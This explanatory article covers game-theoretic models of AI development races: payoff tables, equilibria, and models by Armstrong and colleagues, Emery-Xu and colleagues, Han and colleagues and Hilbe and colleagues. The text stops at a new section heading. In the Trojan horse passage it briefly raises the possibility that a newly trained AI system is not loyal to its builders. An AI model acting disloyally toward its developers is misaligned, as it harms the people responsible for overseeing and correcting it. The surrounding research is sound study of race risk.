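# Game-theoretic models of AI races with changing rules and undecided outcomes

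## What chess fixes in advance and an AI race leaves open

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to study auctions and price wars, and political scientists use it to study arms control. Over roughly the last fifteen years, researchers have produced a small literature applying it to competition among the companies and states developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which commentators usually call the AI race.

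Game theory is most exact for games like chess, where the players know the whole structure before the first move. In AI competition, however, the value of being ahead changes as the technology develops, people disagree about where the contest ends or whether it ends at all, and governments change the rules while it is under way. Whether game theory can still give reliable results depends on which parts of that structure are missing.

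### The parts of a game

A game in the mathematical sense has eight parts, and chess defines all of them. Most come from the International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2023).

| Part | What it settles | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who takes part | Two, White and Black |
| Moves | What a player may do in each position | A rule for every type of piece |
| Order of play | Who acts when | White first, then in alternation |
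| Information | What a player knows when choosing | Everything on the board and every earlier move |
| Results | How the game can come out | A win for White, a win for Black, a draw |
| Payoffs | How much each player values each result | 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss |
| End condition | When the game is over and who, if anyone, has won | Checkmate, stalemate, resignation and several kinds of draw |
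| Common knowledge | Whether each player knows all this, knows that the other knows it, and so on | Both players learn the same published laws |

Chess needs extra rules to guarantee that a game ends. Checkmate alone would not be enough, since two players could move their kings back and forth forever. FIDE therefore declares a draw once the same position has appeared five times, or once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A game can have at most 30 captures (everything but the kings) and 96 pawn moves (six for each of the sixteen pawns), so the 75-move rule by itself limits its length.

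A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values a result, and tournament points are only a stand-in for it. A player who needs half a point to win the tournament values a draw as highly as a win. Because her payoffs differ from those of the players at the next board, she is mathematically playing a different game, although the pieces move in the same way.

A game is fully specified when all of these parts are fixed and known before play. Tournament chess falls slightly short of this. FIDE concedes in the preface to its Laws of Chess that they cannot cover every situation, and it leaves the rest to an arbiter's judgement. But the arbiter's discretion extends only to clocks, conduct and knocked-over pieces, never to how a bishop moves. Mathematicians study only the game on the board, which is fully specified.

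### Working back from the end

When a game is fully specified, an analyst can use backward induction. The analyst starts at the last decision, works out what the player there would choose, takes that choice as given, and steps back one decision at a time.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have a finished model that could use more safety testing. A can release now or wait a month. If A waits, B has the same choice. If B waits too, A chooses once more, and then the game ends.

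| Course of play | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A releases at once | 3 | 1 |
| A waits, B releases | 1 | 4 |
| A and B wait, A then releases | 5 | 2 |
| Both wait throughout | 4 | 5 |

At the last decision, A gets 5 from releasing and 4 from waiting, so A releases. B can foresee this and would release at the decision before, because releasing gives B 4 and waiting would give only 2. A foresees that in turn and releases at once, because an immediate release gives A 3 and waiting would give 1. A ends up with 3 and B with 1, although they would have got 4 and 5 if both had kept waiting. This reasoning starts from the last decision, so it could not begin if neither developer knew which decision was the last.

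Applied to chess, the procedure would label every final position a win, a draw or a loss and carry the labels back to the opening position. Textbooks associate it with the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Zermelo's theorem, as usually stated, is that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. A UCLA chronology of game theory (2017) lists it as the field's first theorem.

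Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated Zermelo's paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and showed that textbooks have altered its argument a good deal. Zermelo argued from sets of continuations and did not use backward induction. He assumed no stopping rule, so play could go on forever, and he counted endless play as a draw. White is in a winning position if some non-empty set of continuations lets White win however Black replies. If no such set exists, White may still have continuations that put off defeat forever, which amounts to a draw. If White lacks those too, Black can force a win.

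Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes. He claimed that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than the game has positions, because a longer win would repeat a position, and the player could have made the later move the first time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed that Zermelo had assumed without proof that the opponent would behave the same way both times. László Kalmár fixed the argument in a paper of 1928–29, which also contains a clear version of the three-way statement.

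Zermelo's proof about chess assumes two players with strictly opposed interests, no element of chance and finitely many positions. AI developers' interests are not strictly opposed if they face a shared disaster, meaning one that ends or ruins every player's payoffs, whoever caused it.

### Specified but unsolved

Zermelo's theorem guarantees that chess has a value under perfect play, but it doesn't establish whether that value is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody has found the answer, and Zermelo remarked that chess would lose its character as a game if it were known exactly.

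Checkers shows what solving a game involves. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) distinguished three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when people know the result of perfect play but no strategy that achieves it, weakly solved when they also have a strategy from the starting position, and strongly solved when they know the result of every position that can arise. Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers and showed that perfect play ends in a draw. Their computers worked backward from the end of the game to value all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in that database. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the project, which began in 1989, took eighteen years with an interruption. *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced a weak solution of Othello,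 also a draw.

Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. Backward calculation has solved every ending with up to seven pieces, except the rare positions where castling is still possible. With Lichess' *Op1*, a database that went online in 2025, it has also solved about 1.3% of the legal positions with eight. The obstacle to solving the full game, which starts with 32 pieces, is computing power, since the rules are fully known. Faster computers would not help in the same way with an AI race, because the analyst does not have the complete rules.

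The rules of chess have changed considerably over time, but they stay fixed during a game. According to the World Chess Hall of Fame (2025), until the late 1400s the piece that became the queen moved one square diagonally, the forerunner of the bishop jumped exactly two, and the rules Europe had inherited let a player win by capturing every enemy piece except the king. Medieval regions also had their own rules, so it helped to know the differences before a game, particularly when playing for money. Modern rules have set dates. FIDE's *Laws of Chess* (2014) applied to competitions starting between 1 July 2014 and 30 June 2017.

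### Best replies and equilibrium

Backward induction suits games in which players take turns and see each other's moves. AI developers often commit at about the same time, without knowing what the others have decided. For such cases, game theorists look for each player's best reply, the choice that gives that player the highest payoff against a given choice by the others. In a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, every player's choice is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing course alone.

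Two small games recur throughout the literature on AI races. In both, each developer chooses between racing, which is developing at full speed, and pacing, which is holding development to the speed at which safety work keeps up. A's payoff stands first in each cell. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the best reply to pacing (4 beats 3) and also to racing (2 beats 1). The only Nash equilibrium has both developers racing for 2 each, although both would prefer 3. The coordination game looks much the same:

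| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only two payoffs have been swapped, the one for pacing together and the one for racing against a rival who paces. But each developer now does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has one equilibrium in which both pace, one in which both race, and a third in which both choose at random. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Pacing is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds one half.

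An onlooker can't tell from behaviour which table applies, since racing on both sides is an equilibrium in both. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a related point about people who infer from the hurry in AI that hurrying must be worthwhile. She imagines chess champions who mistakenly play hard at chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She suspects that going fast may be bad for AI developers even on selfish grounds, which would mean that neither table is right.

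In games with several moves, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose B warns that if A starts a large training run, B will release an untested model. If A holds back, A gets 1 and B gets 3. If A goes ahead, B can retaliate, which leaves both with 0, or do nothing, which gives A 2 and B 1. Holding back, combined with B's plan to retaliate, is a Nash equilibrium because A prefers 1 to 0 and B never has to act. But once A had gone ahead, B would do nothing, since B prefers 1 to 0. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. It requires each player to have a strategy, a complete plan for every contingency, that the player could not gain by abandoning at any point the game could reach. Here, A goes ahead and B does nothing, which is also the result of backward induction. Many race models use a narrower version, Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each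 choice depends only on the present state, meaning the current facts about the race that affect what follows, such as each developer's capability.

Races also take years, so a model needs a way to compare payoffs at different dates. Discounting multiplies a payoff by a factor below 1 for every period of waiting. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a payoff of 100 three years away counts as 72.9 today. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event, such as a disaster, happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant 5% a year, the chance of ten years passing without the event is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

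If the event is a shared disaster after which nobody receives anything, the hazard works like additional impatience. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% yearly hazard, each further year multiplies a payoff by 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. But developers can change the hazard by how they act. Suppose a single developer earns 1 a year by pacing, at a yearly hazard of 2%, or 1.2 a year by racing, at a yearly hazard of 8%. Counted from today with no end date, pacing is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.98), about 8.5, and racing is worth 1.2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.92), about 7.0. Racing is therefore worth less overall, despite its higher yearly payoff. A second developer makes the calculation harder, because each developer also faces the hazard the other creates.

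### The same parts in an AI race

In an AI race, neither the players nor their possible moves are fixed in advance. Firms compete within each country, and new ones enter, although American officials tend to describe a race between two countries. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Anyone who had listed the main players and the available moves beforehand would have had to add OpenAI to the first list and training a transformer to the second.

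An AI race has an order of play and a distribution of information, but both are harder to model than in chess. Developers do not take turns, and they keep secrets. OpenAI disclosed little about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Game theorists have long had tools for simultaneous moves and for secrets. Poker, for example, is fully specified even though players cannot see each other's cards, because everyone knows what is in the deck.

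The end condition is a more serious gap. Arbel and Tokson observe that the space race had a finish line, planting a flag on the Moon, and that AI has no equivalent. Laboratories change places on the leaderboards from month to month, and leads shrink as rivals copy, hire and reverse-engineer. They consider the objection that an AI system good enough to improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one, which would make the start of that process a finish line of sorts. They answer that technology usually brings diminishing returns and that hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. This is a forecast, and others disagree with it. It is clearer that the competitors have no agreed end condition. Game theory can still model a contest without one, since a game can go on forever under fixed rules.

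There is the same disagreement about results and payoffs. The White House's AI Action Plan treats the prize as "global dominance", while Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is worth having in much the same way as a lead in any other globally competitive industry. If competitors disagree this much about what winning would bring, they also lack common knowledge. One government may believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma while another believes it is in a coordination game, and each may be wrong about what the other believes.

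### Four kinds of openness

The mathematics needed for each gap depends on why the missing part is open. That part may be fixed but unknown, it may change by a known law, someone may choose to change it, or it may be unforeseen. The prisoner's dilemma table above is enough to show how these cases differ.

In Grace's Trojan horse analogy, rival cities haul wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to be first, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The contents are fixed but unknown. The corresponding question in AI development is whether a newly trained system will be loyal to the people who built it. Modellers represent this uncertainty with probabilities. Suppose the developers assign probability *q* to being in the coordination game and 1 − *q* to being in the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival paces, pacing is worth 3 + *q* and racing is worth 4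 − *q*, so pacing is the better reply when *q* exceeds one half. Safety research can change *q* without changing which game the developers face.

Other quantities change by a known law. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that go into training it. Arbel and Tokson describe the returns as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the input adds about the same amount of performance. So far as such a law holds, a developer can project next year's capabilities from this year's spending. In the table, suppose the payoff from racing against a pacing rival starts at 4 and falls by a quarter of a point each year, because a developer's lead leaks to its rival faster each year. After four years the payoff reaches 3, and from then on pacing is a best reply to pacing. Both developers can work this out on the first day, so the change is part of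 the game from the start. The law may include chance, as long as the players know the odds.

A change that someone chooses is harder to model. President Biden had imposed basic safety-reporting requirements on AI companies by executive order, and President Trump rescinded the order as one of his first acts in office. This moved the companies from one regime, the set of rules in force at a given time, to another. In the table, a penalty of 1.5 points for racing would cut the payoffs from racing to 2.5 and 0.5, below the 3 and 1 from pacing, so pacing would be the better choice whatever the other developer did. Lifting the penalty would restore the dilemma. But whoever imposes or lifts the penalty has their own aims, and developers can lobby that person or act early in expectation of the decision. A model that treats a regime change as random leaves out both those aims and the developers' attempts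 to influence or anticipate the decision.

There are also changes that nobody has foreseen. Before its inventors thought of the transformer, other developers had not considered it at all. Economists call this unawareness and distinguish it from giving a possibility a low probability. Adjusting the numbers in the table cannot represent unawareness, because the table has no row for the missing possibility. The case of o1 is less clear. Researchers had speculated for years that letting a model compute for longer before answering would give it new abilities, so for them the release settled a question they had already considered. For an official who had never come across that literature, the same release was unforeseen.

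## The simplest models: one prize, one finish, fixed rules

In the first models of the AI race, developers compete for a prize of known size, the race ends when one of them wins it, and the rules stay the same throughout. All three are assumptions about things that remain open in the real race. Some of these models include luck, and in some the developers cannot see how strong their rivals are, but all of them are fully specified games, as poker is.

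### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models extend it. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

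The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, all teams share a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

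Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. Or the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then be the winner, so its payoff would also be just below *s* − Δ. It stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

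*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader would like to be safer still, but if it chose 0.8, the runner-up would get 0.4 by staying behind and almost 0.5 by overtaking. If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win and would get 1 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 0.6, and the runner-up would get 0.5 instead of 0.3.

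The maximum μ measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. When μ is close to 0, skipping precautions outweighs any difference in capability, and in equilibrium nobody takes precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought μ depended largely on the technology, although researchers could favour approaches in which risk-taking gains little. They saw more room to reduce enmity, through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) showed in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a pledge to give away part of the winnings would have the same effect in the model as lower enmity.

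### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might turn out to have. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
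|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. More knowledge always increases the danger in the rows with *e* = 1, but not always in the bottom row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners counts for a great deal. The paper's abstract says the increase always occurs, though the body acknowledges this exception.

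Knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Suppose μ is 2 and *e* is 1. A team that knows only its own capability then sets its safety level at half that number. If the capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.95, and the risk is 5%. If the teams knew both capabilities, the gap of 0.1 would push the risk to 90%. If the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1, the risk is 50% when each team knows only its own and 10% when they know both, because the leader can see that it has room to be careful.

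Which effect prevails depends on how often each situation comes up. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. Teams that know every team's capability take large risks when the top two are close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ.

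In the safest condition, teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that AI researchers knew their resources but had no idea how hard the problem was, which was equivalent to not knowing their capability. That was a fair description in 2013. Developers now have scaling laws and public leaderboards, so they know more about where they stand, and this condition is probably the least realistic in the model.

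The result also depends on the highest score winning for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where exp is the exponential function. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 73% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

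The simplest case has two states of equal and known capability, with *e* = 1. Each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, it loses *d*/2, because it wins less safely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Its chance of winning also rises by *md*/4, and each extra win is worth *s*. The loss and the gain balance when *s* = 2/*m*, so if *m* is 2 or less, both states take every precaution. At *m* = 5 the chance of disaster is 60%, and at *m* = 10 it is 80%.

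Luck therefore improves safety most when capabilities are public and the rivals are close, which is also when public knowledge adds the most risk. In simulations with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6 and safer when it was below. A government deciding whether to reveal its progress would need to know whether *m* was above that threshold, but Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify.

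They expect it to be low early in a research programme and high near the end, and they illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. But the war could explain the spending and the secrecy just as well. They also cite the missile race of the 1950s, in which the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits the prediction that a state will take risks if it thinks it is behind but cannot see its rival's capability, although the figures count missiles and the model is about safety.

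Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since in a real race the loser runs dangerous tests too. When both sides' precautions count equally, each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities and *e* is 1, this can halve the equilibrium safety level.

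### The number of competitors

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When capabilities are public, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the average gap between the top two teams shrinks as more teams join. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

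Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about companies. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

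An invented example shows how this can happen. Four firms are racing for a prize worth 4, and a catastrophe would cost every firm 10, including those outside the race. The chance of catastrophe is 30%, and a fifth competitor would raise it to 31%. A fifth firm has an expected payoff of −3 if it stays out. If it enters with a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.69 × 0.2 × 4 − 3.1, or about −2.5, so it enters. Yet even a firm sure of winning would have an expected payoff of only 0.69 × 4 − 3.1, or about −0.3.

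Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they raise the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the same cutoff. Below it, firms may put enough of the extra money into safety to lower the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms, and Dziuda suggested combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

Whether each lab races harder as more labs join depends on the source of the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) derived that each lab races harder, assuming that the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, each may slow down as others join, although total risk still rose in Gan's calibrated examples.

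Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. This kind of delay can't happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the first AI determines the outcome before anyone can learn from it.

### Near and distant finishes

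*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes *W* rounds for a developer who always takes precautions. In each round a developer plays safe, which costs *c*, or unsafe, which costs nothing and makes its work *v* times faster. A developer who never takes precautions therefore finishes in *W*/*v* rounds. The developers split a market income of *b* in every round according to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, and developers who tie for first share it.

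If others discover that a developer is playing unsafely, it earns no market income that round. A developer that ignores safety throughout also has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population by imitation. Their 100 simulated developers compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some always play safe, some never do, and some begin safely and then repeat their rival's last move.

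With a final prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, compared with a market income of 4. The finish is near, and market income hardly matters. The table shows average payoffs per round for *v* = 1.5 and *p* = 60%, leaving out market income and costs and counting the prize as 1 per safe round. As before, A's payoff is listed first.

| Near finish | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
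|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| A plays unsafe | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Two safe developers share the prize equally, so each gets 0.5. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers choose to be unsafe, even though both would do better if both were safe.

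More generally, developers do better if all of them play safe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe play spreads by imitation only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). Above that second threshold, playing safe earns more than taking the risk against a rival who is equally likely to do either. For *v* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers all gain by taking the risk. Between 33% and 78%, regulation that enforces safety makes them better off. Above 78%, they play safe without regulation.

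Between the thresholds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until *p* passes 67%. It then becomes a coordination game, because playing safe is the best reply to a safe rival. Imitation still leads to unsafe play in the coordination game, but developers who could reason about each other would need only a credible assurance that the rest would play safe to do so themselves.

If the race takes a million rounds instead, the prize is worth a hundredth of a point per round, and market income determines the outcome. In the next table, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, as in the paper, and *v* is still 1.5. Others discover unsafe play half the time, and *p* is 20%.

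| Distant finish | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 1, 1 | 1.8, 0.96 |
| A plays unsafe | 0.96, 1.8 | 1.2, 1.2 |

Playing safe is now a developer's best reply whatever its rival does, partly because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught. So everyone plays safe and earns 1, although each would earn 1.2 if all played unsafe. The dilemma is reversed, and Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases regulators should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

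The distance to the finish can therefore reverse the advice. At *p* = 60%, developers near the finish need regulation to make them play safe, while those far away, with the same chance of discovery, play safe without it. At *p* = 20%, developers near the finish commonly play unsafe and all profit from it, while those far away are more cautious than is good for them.

"For their own good" is a serious restriction, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff among developers, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. A 20% risk is easier to accept if the setback is a cancelled product than if bystanders get hurt. When they tested setbacks that competitors share, the near-finish results stayed the same, but developers in the distant-finish race became more willing to take risks. Adding competitors widened the range in which a near-finish race needs regulation,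 since one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

The baseline model also assumes that every developer competes with every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks. A grid in which everyone has four neighbours changed almost nothing, but networks with a few highly connected developers and many poorly connected ones greatly reduced unsafe play, whether the finish was near or distant. Firms and states differ considerably in influence, so the baseline model may overstate the need for general regulation, and rules aimed at the few best-connected developers might do much to reduce unsafe play.

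### What the models hold fixed

In all of these models the number of competitors and the rules stay the same during a race, and everyone knows what winning means. The researchers also name limits of their own:

| Model | Held fixed | Limits the researchers name |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One level of enmity for all teams, one choice of safety each | Enmity could differ between teams, knowledge of capabilities could be vague, and teams could adjust step by step |
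| Emery-Xu and colleagues | What states know, how decisive the race is, who takes part and with what budget | States could spy, disclose, make agreements or stay out, and decisiveness could change or be a matter of private belief |
| Han and colleagues | The number of rounds and the final prize | Exposed misconduct or public distrust could lengthen the race, and AGI might require the results of several races |

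Armstrong and colleagues knew that their model left out a lot but thought it was enough to give useful insights. Han and colleagues argued that there was little alternative to simple models, because data on a technology's effects arrive only once people use it widely, when it is already hard to control. Bova and colleagues suggested that because the Armstrong model is so simple, many similar models would probably lead to the same conclusions.

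Later work supports some of the simple model's conclusions but not others. Enmity still lowers safety when Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more competitors mean more risk in a model built on different assumptions. The warning about public information is weaker, since it reverses when the race is less decisive. The model's simplicity made this reversal visible, because only one assumption had changed. But the model uses a single value of *m*, the decisiveness of the race, from start to finish, while in Emery-Xu and colleagues' own account of the atomic bomb, decisiveness rose sharply between 1939 and 1942.

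## Payoffs that change as the race goes on

In the previous section's models, developers' choices decide who wins but do not change the payoffs. Real developers change the payoffs as they race. A stronger model earns more than the one before it, and hurried work can create new dangers.

### Games that move between states

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described a game that moves among several states, each with its own payoffs. In each round, the players choose actions simultaneously and receive the payoffs for the current state. The game then stays in that state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend on the state and the players' actions. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. A repeated game is the special case with only one state.

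A stochastic game is still fully specified, because the players know every payoff and probability from the start. Shapley required play to end with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped that condition, which matters for a race with no agreed finish.

Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues used the framework to study shared resources that deteriorate when people exploit them in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018). In their main example, two players are in one of two games. A player who cooperates loses 1 in either game, while the other player gains 2 in game 1 but only 1.2 in game 2.

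| Game 1 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

| Game 2 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.2, 0.2 | −1, 1.2 |
| A defects | 1.2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Games 1 and 2 are both prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperating corresponds to pacing and defecting to racing. The players play game 1 only if both cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise they play game 2.

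Suppose both players follow the win-stay, lose-shift rule, cooperating if they both did the same thing in the last round and defecting otherwise. If one player defects once, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after that. The table shows the defector's total payoff over those three rounds.

| | Keeps cooperating | Defects once |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 in every round | 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
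| Game 2 in every round | 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| The two games linked | 3 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |

A defector neither gains nor loses in game 1 alone and gains in game 2 alone, but loses when the games are linked. The defector forgoes a round of cooperation and then has to cooperate in the poorer game before returning to the better one. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the benefits in the two games and *c* is the cost, the rule is an equilibrium when 2*b*₁ − *b*₂ is at least 2*c*. In simulations where players imitate successful players, Hilbe and colleagues found that the linked games led quickly towards full cooperation, while neither game alone produced much cooperation.

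The result concerns simple strategies that depend only on the previous round. Patient players who can remember more could sustain cooperation in either game by threatening never to cooperate again, so changing payoffs help cooperation but are not necessary for it.

Payoffs that worsen after defection encourage cooperation most when the harm comes quickly. In a version with four players and five states, players cooperated 90% of the time when any defection led straight to the worst payoffs, 77% when the decline was gradual and 68% when it was delayed. When the resource never declined, they cooperated 15% of the time. In another version, each defection carried some chance of permanently ending all profitable play, which is close to a shared disaster. Average payoffs were highest when that chance was small but above zero.

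### Strategies that look only at the present

Shapley proved that his games have a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each choice depends only on the current state. His proof covered two players with strictly opposed interests, and Fink extended it to any number of players and any payoffs, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

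With a discount factor of 0.9, Hilbe and colleagues' linked games have a Markov perfect equilibrium in which both players cooperate in game 1 and would defect in game 2. Cooperating is worth 1 a round, or 10 in total after discounting, while defecting would bring 2 once and nothing afterwards. The players need no memory, because being in game 2 is the penalty for defecting. If they played either game alone, there would be only one state, so a Markov strategy would have nothing to respond to and both would always defect. In either game alone, players with a memory could instead cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Cooperating would then be worth 10 in game 1, against 2 for defecting, and 2 in game 2, against 1.2 for defecting.

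Ignoring history can therefore remove cooperation from a model. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, note that punishments based on past events that no longer affect payoffs greatly enlarge the set of equilibria. Modellers often see this as a reason to leave such punishments out, since a model with hundreds of equilibria predicts very little. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, argue that leaving them out sharpens predictions and shows what the state variables contribute. They also argue on principle that bygones should be bygones and that only significant parts of the past should have a significant influence.

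The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that under such strategies, people's beliefs are strangely unaffected by how others have behaved. If someone has demanded 60% of a sum in each of 17 rounds of bargaining, their opponent still expects a demand of 50% in the next. Rivals would likewise treat an AI company with a record of breaking promises to pace itself the same as one that had always kept them, provided the two had equal capabilities. Maskin and Tirole sympathise, but they answer that Rubinstein is describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences, in which case a modeller should include beliefs about those preferences in the state.

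Bhaskar and colleagues defend Markov equilibria in a different way. They prove that if players move one at a time and at most one of them remembers the distant past, only Markov equilibria survive small private shocks to the players' payoffs. AI developers do not take turns, so this defence does not apply to them.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

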